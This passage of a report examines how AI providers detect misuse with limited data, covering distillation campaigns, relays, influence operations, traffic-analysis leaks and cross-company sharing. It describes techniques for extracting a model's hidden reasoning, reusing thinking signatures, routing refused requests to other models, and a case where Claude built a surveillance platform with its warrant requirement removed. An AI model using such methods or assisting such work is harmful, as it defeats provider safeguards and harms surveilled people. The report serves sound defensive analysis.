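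The relay case supports checking users more than it supports storing text. Anthropic's classifier blocked every exchange connected with the original grant application without needing an archive. Zero data retention hid the rest of the platform's traffic, which may have been mostly ordinary science, like most of the state-linked research in Anthropic's 30-day search.

Stored text would have helped Anthropic learn how many people used the platform and what they wanted. In the other relay it investigated, which served more than a dozen customers through a single account, Anthropic could isolate one customer's work and establish that the job took about an hour. It could hardly have done this from message counts alone. But even with stored text, Anthropic could not have learned whether a scientist's stated affiliation was true or what the platform asked other companies' models after Claude refused.

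A provider can verify its direct customers, but a relay exists to let people use the model through an account in somebody else's name. A trusted access programme would therefore have to verify the person using the model and keep checking that the account had not changed hands. That would be a heavy burden for every user, so it makes more sense to require it in a few dangerous fields than for people writing adverts or tax letters.

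### Summaries in place of conversations

One compromise is to let software read conversations and show people only summaries. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, does this. A model first reduces each conversation to a short description, such as "asks for help with a research budget", and leaves out names and other private details. Clio then groups similar descriptions, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a summary of two people's conversations could expose them.

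Clio can find coordination that a check on single conversations would miss. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke its rules. For safety work, Anthropic allows a few employees to trace a suspicious group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. Banning those accounts would be hard without this access, but it removes much of the privacy that Clio's summaries give the people in the group.

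The minimum group size could also conceal a relay. If the system counts accounts, dozens of scientists whose requests go through one account look like a single user, and a rule meant to protect individuals hides all of them. Counting conversations would avoid this, but a project with only a few relevant conversations could still fall below the minimum.

Clio also needs text to summarise. In principle, a provider could write the description while answering a ZDR customer's request and then discard the original. But a description such as "asks for help with the purchase of a rival bank" would be damaging if it leaked, even without the bank's name. Many law firms probably would not accept storing such descriptions as zero retention, though this depends on the contract.

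### Computation on sealed hardware

Another compromise lets a provider's software examine text that its employees cannot read. Confidential computing does this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot look inside.

The process has four steps:

1. The chip loads a program into protected memory and calculates a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
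2. The chip signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. This step is called attestation.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects. If they match, it sends its data in encrypted form, which only the protected program can unlock.
4. The program decrypts the data, runs the model and any safety checks, and releases only the answer and perhaps a short alert.

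AI models mostly run on specialised chips, which complicates this. *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, describes two solutions. Some AI chips have the protection built in. For chips without it, a protected ordinary processor has to handle the data.

Apple, Google and Meta already run services of this kind, according to the LessWrong essay. It argues that these services offer a weaker guarantee than end-to-end encryption, because users must still trust the hardware's manufacturer, outside network operators and the system that monitors for abuse. Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so someone independent has to inspect the code, and inspect it again after each update.

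In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads work on privacy infrastructure at OpenAI, argues that these techniques can support strong safety checks without making routine human access the default. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

Suppose a system like this flags a vaccine laboratory, and the laboratory appeals. The provider knows that the alert is severe and concerns biology, but cannot read the text to check whether the alert is mistaken. It must either trust the laboratory's explanation, ask for the text, or cut off a possibly innocent customer.

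OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, previewed on 19 August 2026, works under the same restriction. Customers keep the text on their own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customers control. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the system with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

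Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar product, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Its automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic, which the customer can store in its own cloud account. The product sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic designed it with large banks and other established companies.

Both designs would have made the May investigation harder. An alert reading "biology, severe" would have omitted the link to a military institute, which was partly why Anthropic's staff looked further. Software could check for military affiliations, but only if someone had thought to add that check beforehand.

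Sending alerts to the customer makes sense for a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to find the thief. It would be a mistake if the customer were a relay, because the operator would learn which requests had attracted attention and could send similar ones to another model. But Anthropic restricts the product to eligible organisations, so a relay would more likely gain access through an honest company's account. That company's security staff would then see the alert and could read the requests behind it.

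## Copying campaigns and what usage patterns show without content

Providers keep usage metadata even under zero data retention. This metadata has probably been most useful against companies that copy a model by sending it huge numbers of requests through false accounts. Anthropic describes several such campaigns in its September 2026 threat report and attributes them to Chinese AI companies.

### How one company copies another's model

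In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when a company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without authorisation.

Anthropic can see the prompts and answers, but the training happens on the copier's own machines. The requests can also look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives an example of a prompt that an honest analyst might also write, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

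The copiers especially wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers. Anthropic tries to keep the full reasoning from users. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting it. Most of the tricks failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the copied reasoning to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Anthropic could not have observed this training directly, and it doesn't publish its evidence for the claim. Some of the evidence may have come from the copiers' other uses of Claude. Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, and another Chinese company, SenseTime, used it to write distillation software and monitor training runs.

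### Busy accounts and quiet accounts

Traffic that Anthropic links to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged roughly 850 exchanges that day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A person could not type that many prompts by hand, but an honest programmer's automated coding tool might send as many on a busy day.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, spread its requests much more thinly. Over ten days it relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account. The customers thought Kimi was answering them, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

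Many people send a chatbot more than six messages in a morning, so a limit low enough to catch these accounts would also catch a large share of honest users. The requests came from real customers doing real work, which would have made them look even more ordinary. The network sent about 30,000 requests a day, but an investigator could see that total only after working out which accounts belonged together.

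Other campaigns fell between these extremes. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes an earlier accusation that Anthropic made against Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June 2026. The averages in the table assume that each company spread its traffic evenly over its accounts.

| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
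|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |

The real traffic was probably less even. Zhipu rotated through its accounts, so those in use on a given day may have been much busier than average. Moonshot's network may also have carried requests for other customers. In February, Anthropic described a relay with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones.

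### How a provider links the accounts

Anthropic doesn't publish its method for grouping accounts into clusters. An investigator can start with one banned account and search for others that share its payment card, network addresses, device details or sign-up time. Details that unrelated users rarely share make better links. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for forty accounts paying with one card, but students at one university may all use the same network address.

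Timing can also link accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, which it took as a sign of load balancing, or dividing work among many accounts so that none handles too much. In a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese company, nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. One customer might switch that quickly, but it would be strange for a large group of supposedly unrelated customers to do so together.

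Copiers try to hide the links between their accounts. One pool of accounts that Alibaba used had disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Each account could then have its own email address, card number and apparent location. Using all three is unusual enough to be a clue, but a weak one, because some honest people also take trouble to protect their privacy.

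Investigators can't necessarily tell which company is behind a cluster of accounts. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an investigator who relied only on shared cards and addresses might have identified the relay but mistaken its customers for one company. To attribute the February campaigns, Anthropic also used what it calls "request metadata". It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it doesn't specify which details made this possible. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms.

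Anthropic prefers to attribute a whole network to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time, because relays replace lost accounts quickly. An investigator who already knows how an organisation works may recognise its new accounts sooner, but attribution doesn't prevent replacement, as Alibaba showed when it moved to a second pool of accounts.

### Which clues came from the text

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from content. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Zhipu had Claude clean up captured reasoning for use in training. A list of times and payment cards would not have revealed either practice. Anthropic also uses classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

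One technique left a clue that a program might detect without interpreting the text. When Claude answers, it returns a coded reference to its reasoning, called a thinking signature, which lets later requests in the same conversation draw on that reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. A program could compare signatures to find any that were reused in a different conversation. This would take more than counting requests or checking who paid, because the program would have to inspect the request itself.

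The published accounts therefore don't show that Anthropic detected any of these campaigns from metadata alone. Anthropic seems to have used metadata to work out which accounts belonged together and who was using them, and content to see what they were doing. Without the content, Moonshot's network could have looked like an ordinary relay selling Claude to people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic forbids that too, so it could have banned the accounts without knowing that anyone was copying its model.

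### What the accused companies have said

Outsiders cannot check these figures because only Anthropic has the full logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Reuters reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which covers the September accusations, includes no reply from any of the companies.

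In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) also report that Alibaba had not responded. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who said distillation was common throughout the industry and the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese technology. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to covert copying through fraudulent accounts, which Tian's point about the technique doesn't address.

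China's Ministry of Commerce has answered similar accusations from US officials about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. It said that the American actions "lack any actual evidence" and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry was responding to threats of sanctions, not to the account figures that Anthropic published in September.

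### A fake-news operation with 29 accounts

Some operations use many accounts but send very few requests. In a case it calls GTG-54006, Anthropic found one person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news in Bengali. The stories promoted the Awami League, which lost power in 2024, and attacked its opponents. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the work.

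The operator used a program named "fake_news_3.py" to request batches of content from Claude, each with 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of only three or four per account over the whole operation.

Anthropic doesn't say whether each batch took one request or several. Even if the program had requested every headline, story and image prompt separately, the known output would have required about 3,300 requests, or 114 per account. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, an average account sent more than that in under four hours.

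The batches might have left a faint pattern, because a program that always requests the same set of items gets answers of similar length. But an online shop that generates product descriptions would leave the same pattern. The text revealed much more, because the operator called the output "fake news", wanted it simple enough for villagers to understand, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". A single batch with comments like these could have exposed the operation, whereas even thousands of Moonshot's relayed requests might have looked like legitimate work.

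Anthropic found the operation through internal investigations but doesn't explain how it linked the 29 accounts. It expects the operator to return and has built detectors for the operation's "behavioral signatures", which it doesn't describe.

The operator turned the stories into videos for YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. A second program scheduled YouTube uploads at least a month ahead, so videos already in the queue could have appeared after Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but could not identify every channel that carried the output, and it found no evidence that the videos reached a wider audience.

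### Why rare abuse produces false alarms

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts and 10,000 of them are abusive. Its detector catches 99% of abusive accounts and flags 1% of innocent ones. It finds 9,900 abusive accounts but also flags 999,900 innocent ones, so only about 1% of the accounts it flags are abusive.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here *b* is the share of all accounts that are abusive, *r* is the share of abusive accounts that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of innocent accounts that it wrongly flags. When abuse is rare, *f* matters far more than *r*. In this example, catching every abusive account would add only 100 correct flags. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.001% would reduce wrongly flagged accounts to about 1,000, and about 91% of flags would be correct.

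If the provider automatically banned every flagged account, it would cut off a million innocent customers along with 9,900 abusers when using the less accurate detector. Even with the better detector, it would wrongly ban about 1,000 people, some of whom might depend on the model for their work. Automatic bans therefore need an extremely low false-alarm rate and a quick appeals process.

Human review is safer but labor-intensive. At five minutes per account, checking the million false alarms would take about 83,000 hours. Reviewers would also struggle to settle many cases if the provider had not kept the text.

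A provider can respond to a weak signal with something milder than a ban. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, its systems can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. An honest user can keep their account by giving the company an identity document, but asking a million innocent people for documents would be a serious intrusion.

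Clustering can make the same detector much more useful, because it lets the provider search where abuse is common. Suppose 20,000 accounts share payment cards with a banned network and half of them are abusive. The detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent accounts would find 9,900 abusive accounts and flag only 100 innocent ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. But a mistaken link can affect many people at once. If an investigator treats a company's shared office network as evidence of a single fraudster, every employee may lose access.

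### What other online services learn from metadata

Messaging services and social networks have used metadata against abuse for much longer than AI companies. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed 13 people from 11 organisations between April and June 2021. The services they described included WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and several smaller sites. She asked how each service detected 12 kinds of abuse, and whether metadata, user reports or automated content scanning was most useful for detecting each kind.

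Nine respondents said their services used metadata. All nine used network addresses, account names and the frequency or volume of an account's actions, and applied metadata to spam and bots. Only five used it against false information, and two against hate speech. Several said metadata could lead them to send a case to a human moderator, which is more cautious than an automatic ban.

Respondents ranked user reports first or joint first for every kind of abuse except child sexual abuse imagery, for which they strongly preferred content scanning. Metadata was never the sole top choice among all 13 respondents. But among the nine whose services scanned content, metadata came first for detecting bots and tied with content scanning for detecting spam. For false information, five respondents chose user reports, three chose metadata and none chose scanning.

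The survey is too small to represent online services. Pfefferkorn recruited many respondents through professional contacts, most of the organisations were American, and the survey didn't define "most useful". The respondents reported their views, which nobody tested against actual detections. Still, it makes sense that metadata would work better for bots than for hate speech, because a bot behaves differently from a person, while a single insulting message can come from an account that otherwise behaves normally.

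An AI provider can rely less on user reports than these services can. Such reports usually come from people who receive abuse, but someone who uses a model to write a scam has no reason to report it. Unless the victim or another company contacts the provider, the provider lacks the method that these respondents valued most.

### Guessing a topic from encrypted traffic

Metadata can sometimes reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone monitoring an internet connection could often detect a particular topic in encrypted conversations with a chatbot. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words in those pieces but not their sizes or the time between them.

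The Microsoft researchers used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version to 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings alone, and tested them on 20 versions left out of the training.

They scored the classifiers on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) and recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The paper's summary puts all 17 above 98%, but its detailed results show four of them slightly below that. Google's and Amazon's models were harder to monitor, with scores between about 71% and 84%.

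McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the classifiers would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that the classifiers would find 5% to 20% of those conversations with 100% precision. They warn that these projections are extrapolated from their test results.

A classifier that finds 20% of the relevant conversations would make an average of 0.2 correct flags for every 10,000 unrelated conversations. If it wrongly flagged just one of the 11,716 Quora questions, or about 0.85 per 10,000, its precision would fall to about 19%. The projection of 100% means only that the test produced no false alarms at those settings, and a real network could still produce some. For four models, the projected precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier had to find 50% of the relevant conversations instead of 20%.

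McDonald and Bar Or present the technique as a privacy threat, because an internet company or government could use it to find people discussing a forbidden subject. They tested three defences: adding random text to vary the size of each piece, sending several words together, and inserting fake packets. In their main comparison, each reduced the classifier's score by only about 3.5 to 5 percentage points. OpenAI and Microsoft have added random text to their streamed answers.

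A model provider can examine the text of a request while answering it, so it doesn't need this technique then. But the results suggest that detailed records of size and timing could reveal something about a customer's conversations even after the provider deletes the text. Such records would be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because a law student, a bank's compliance officer and a money launderer could all ask whether money laundering is legal, and their traffic might look the same.

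### Which abuses leave a pattern

Usage patterns reveal the most when an abuser needs many requests or accounts. A company that distils a model usually needs a large number of examples, so it must send heavy traffic through a few accounts or coordinate many. Payments, addresses and timing can also link the accounts that relays and account farms use.

A copier can avoid leaving these traces by buying conversations that someone else collected. Anthropic found that SenseTime's training material included conversations bought from data vendors. These came from people using Claude through other companies' applications and routing services, so Anthropic's logs would have shown the intermediary and perhaps its users' ordinary work, but no requests from SenseTime.

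Legitimate customers can also have high volume. The dating studio sent about as many messages as a lawful companion app might, and a software company with automated coding tools may send far more. Metadata can show that a customer is large or automated, but not whether it is deceiving anyone.

Abuses that need only a few outputs are the hardest to detect from usage patterns. A romance scammer may send no more requests than someone practising a foreign language, and Steve Kramer needed only one short recording for his robocall. In these cases, a provider has to rely on the text, an outside report, or a link to an account it already suspects.

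## Operators who switch models or run their own

A provider can't see what an operator does with another company's model, however well it links the operator's accounts on its own platform. OpenAI banned an influence operation in June 2024, and in April 2025 Anthropic exposed what looked like a new one. OpenAI later concluded that the same actor was behind both.

### One actor, two providers

OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes operators who used API accounts to write comments for fake people on X and Facebook. The comments often praised Azerbaijan, but they also promoted the United Arab Emirates as a safe place to invest, criticised President Macron in French and discussed cryptocurrency. OpenAI thought this mixture might mean that the operators were a company working for several clients. They used OpenAI's models to invent biographies, analyse other people's posts and draft replies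 in many languages. Investigators matched about 150 social media accounts to the activity. The most-followed account they found on X had 222 followers.

The service that Anthropic exposed ran over 100 accounts on the same two networks, apparently for clients in several countries. Claude wrote comments and decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. According to The Hacker News (2025), the service ran at least four campaigns, including some that promoted the UAE's business climate and politicians in Kenya. The operators kept each persona's traits and past activity in structured files so that it behaved consistently. They set accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. Anthropic thought the work resembled state-backed campaigns but could not confirm who was behind it.

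In October 2025 OpenAI linked this service to the actor behind A2Z, and said Anthropic's detailed public report had made the connection possible. OpenAI did not publish the details that matched. Both operations praised the UAE's business climate on the same social networks, but another firm could easily have sold the same work. A shared account name or network address would be much better evidence.

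Read together, the two reports show that the actor kept operating after OpenAI banned it and gave Anthropic's model more of the decisions. The ban had seemed unusually effective when A2Z was considered alone, because the social media accounts that OpenAI had identified fell silent throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Some resumed in late August, and a few of their new posts looked AI-generated, but OpenAI's models had not written them. Anthropic's case, without that history, looked like a new and sophisticated business. Neither company has said when the actor began using Claude, so it may have switched after the ban or used both models all along.

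### A tip about a returning operator

Anthropic's public report appeared ten months after OpenAI's ban, but a private tip can arrive while an operator is still active. In a case Anthropic calls GTG-54004, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account producing political posts in Kenya.

The user supplied talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets meant to look like spontaneous public opinion. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election. The user ran the same process for retail brands, including one promotion with a link in every fifth post. Much of the account's work could therefore have passed for an ordinary marketing agency's. Knowing that another provider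 had already caught the user would have made the political posts much easier to interpret.

Anthropic removed the account and built detectors for similar behaviour. It rated the operation Category One on the Breakout Scale because the posts stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. The posts favoured the governing coalition, but Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved. It hasn't published what the tip contained or how quickly it acted.

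### How AI companies pass on indicators

Investigators can contact another company directly, as OpenAI did here and as WhatsApp did in the Poipet case. They can also publish what they know. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI began investigating after reviewing indicators in one of Meta's threat reports. OpenAI later found that the operation had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Small companies and independent researchers can use published indicators too, but the operator can read them and change methods.

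Some sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025, its members agreed to exchange information about three subjects. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as weaknesses in models, attempts to manipulate models or access them without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons.

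The list doesn't mention fraud or influence operations. A new user who asks for 50 tweets about electricity prices doesn't fit any of the three subjects well. The Forum says this narrow scope puts the right specialists in touch and spares them irrelevant reports. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Investigators probably share tips about scammers and propagandists mostly through direct contact with each other.

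### What limits the exchange

Privacy limits what AI companies can send each other, as it does with messaging services. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed sharing hashed prompts, so that another provider could look for matches among its own customers' prompts without reading anyone else's. Since any change to a prompt changes its hash, the method could catch software that sends a fixed instruction, as Alibaba's did, but would rarely catch a person who types each prompt by hand.

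Investigators use different names for the same group. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with phishing attacks that one security company attributes to "UNK_DROPPITCH" and another to "UTA0388". The two companies also have different names for what appears to be the same malware. Someone who searched for only one set of names could miss evidence recorded under the other. In at least one case, the email address used to open a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. A shared address like this helps investigators connect an account to an attack even when they use different names for the group.

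Competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals, has also made companies cautious. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about distillation through the Forum. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned that the companies might break the law if they exchanged large amounts of user data or information used to set prices. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, later testified that members had been careful even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes this testimony to support a bill that the article's authors helped shape.

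That bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would protect companies that share information in good faith about a list of security risks that doesn't include fraud or influence operations. A Russian or Chinese state campaign might qualify if it posed a significant threat to national security, but the Kenyan marketer and the Cambodian scammers almost certainly would not. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether existing law allows enough cooperation on safety.

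Competition law seems a smaller obstacle for the cases in these threat reports than for distillation, where rivals might have to agree on whom to serve or when to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly share indicators of scams and propaganda with other companies, and the Kenyan tip passed between direct competitors.

Sharing also fails when a company doesn't take part. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member of the Forum, and neither is any startup. The Record describes criminal chatbots built on Grok's API. xAI, as the company was then called, could in theory have identified them by their system prompts and cut them off. Criminals also sell chatbots built on Mixtral, an open-weight model. When they host it themselves, as they can, there is no API key for a provider to revoke.

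### CopyCop and its own Llama models

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news websites. In its 2025 report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, the security company Recorded Future counted more than 300 sites that the network set up that year. Many pose as local news outlets in the United States, France or Germany. Recorded Future believes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

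The network uses a language model to rewrite real news articles and publishes invented stories among them. Recorded Future concludes from several kinds of evidence that the operators very likely run this model themselves instead of paying for a commercial one.

| Evidence | What it supports | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A model's reply left in a published article, giving its "knowledge cutoff" as January 2023 | A model wrote the text, possibly a version of Llama | Models can misstate this date, and the closest Llama model's is March 2023 |
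| A script for Ollama, software that runs models locally, visible in a French television interview with Dougan | He had the tools to run his own model | It doesn't show which articles the model wrote |
| A login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface, on a domain tied to Dougan | The same | It doesn't show which model was behind it |
| Dougan's statements in 2025 that he used an "uncensored" Llama and no commercial API | He had rejected commercial models | He may exaggerate, and the interview with the second claim is no longer available |
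| Findings by the Washington Post and the US Treasury | The GRU helped pay for his servers | They don't identify the model behind a given article |

Together this is good evidence that Dougan ran his own models, because the script and the login page don't rely on his own claims. The evidence for which model he used is much weaker. Recorded Future suggests two altered versions of Llama, partly because they were the most popular uncensored ones available, and it calls the original model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others. Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* states without qualification that the network relies on uncensored versions of an open-source model, while parts of the longer report say only that this is "likely".

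Running their own model caused problems for the operators. Removing a model's safety training can make it worse at following instructions, and CopyCop's model sometimes failed to produce text in the format the operators' software needed. One "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine ended with the model's note about how it had rewritten the original. But the suspected models are small and date from 2024, so an operator starting now could choose a much better one.

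### A surveillance system that outlasted the ban

An operator can also use a commercial model to build a system that runs without the model. Anthropic found that a Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform called "Lakana 360" for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but the subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes dossiers.

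Claude did most of the engineering, so Anthropic could describe the design in detail. But the agency runs the finished platform on its own premises with local models. Banning the consultant interrupted the design work but left the platform running. Anthropic cannot see whose dossiers the agency requests or what happens to those people. The ban may still make the software harder to repair, although the consultant could use another company's model.

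### Does monitoring only move abuse elsewhere?

Critics of stricter monitoring can point to CopyCop and argue that monitoring merely drives abusers to open-weight models, where no provider can watch them. Many such models are available. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 online repositories of open-weight models with altered safety behaviour. In its tests, unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe prompts, and modified ones with substantially more.

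The lower quality of open-weight models is also less of a barrier than it was. Just Security cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that they trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Writing 50 tweets about electricity prices requires much less skill than hacking, so a propagandist could have used an open-weight model for it some time ago. Operators can also switch models for only some requests. The scientists' relay sent Claude the requests Claude would answer and sent the rest to more permissive models.

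Yet some operators with good alternatives still use ChatGPT or Claude. The Chinese groups that posted about American data centres and tariffs used ChatGPT, which they had to reach through virtual private networks, even though China's covert campaigns favour locally run Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why. The consultant in Mali built local models into Lakana 360 but used Claude to write its software. Running a model also takes hardware and somebody to maintain it, and the GRU reportedly helped Dougan pay for his.

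These cases show that monitoring doesn't drive every operator away, but they can't show how many it does, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only the operators who use their models. The cases also occurred under the present level of monitoring, and stricter checks might persuade more operators to leave.

The A2Z case gives a rough idea of how much a ban can disrupt an operator who could switch models. If switching had been easy, the 150 accounts could have resumed within days, but they were silent for many weeks. OpenAI attributes this to the operation's reliance on AI at so many stages of its work. But OpenAI had also shared information with other companies, whose actions may have contributed, and a client may have stopped paying.

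Moving to another model is probably easiest for operators who produce short posts and simple scam messages, which small models can write. It should be harder for a project like Lakana 360, where a better model saves months of engineering. That difference will shrink as open-weight models improve.

### What investigators can still find

An operator who runs a private model still has to put websites and posts where people can see them. Recorded Future (2024) linked twelve early CopyCop sites through shared security certificates, website designs, invented journalists and hosting. In 2025 it found 35 American-themed sites that the operators had registered in one day. The web service Cloudflare concealed where most of them were hosted, but researchers traced them to one network address. They also found at least 43 disposable email addresses behind groups of CopyCop's French sites.

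Two social media accounts that regularly promoted CopyCop's stories posted identical text about Moldova within 20 minutes of each other. A social network can detect this kind of coordination without knowing which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all.

Public traces rarely reveal who is paying for an operation, so investigators may need its internal files, such as the leaked documents on Politology. A system like Lakana 360 publishes nothing, so leaks and the mobile companies' records may be the only evidence left after the developer's account is gone.

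Domain records can expose a site before its operator makes full use of it. When Recorded Future published its findings, 29 of the 35 American sites had carried only rewritten news and none of CopyCop's original false stories. But a researcher who finds such a site has to persuade a hosting company or domain registrar to close it. CopyCop has prepared for closures by keeping copies of some French sites at the addresses of other sites in its network.
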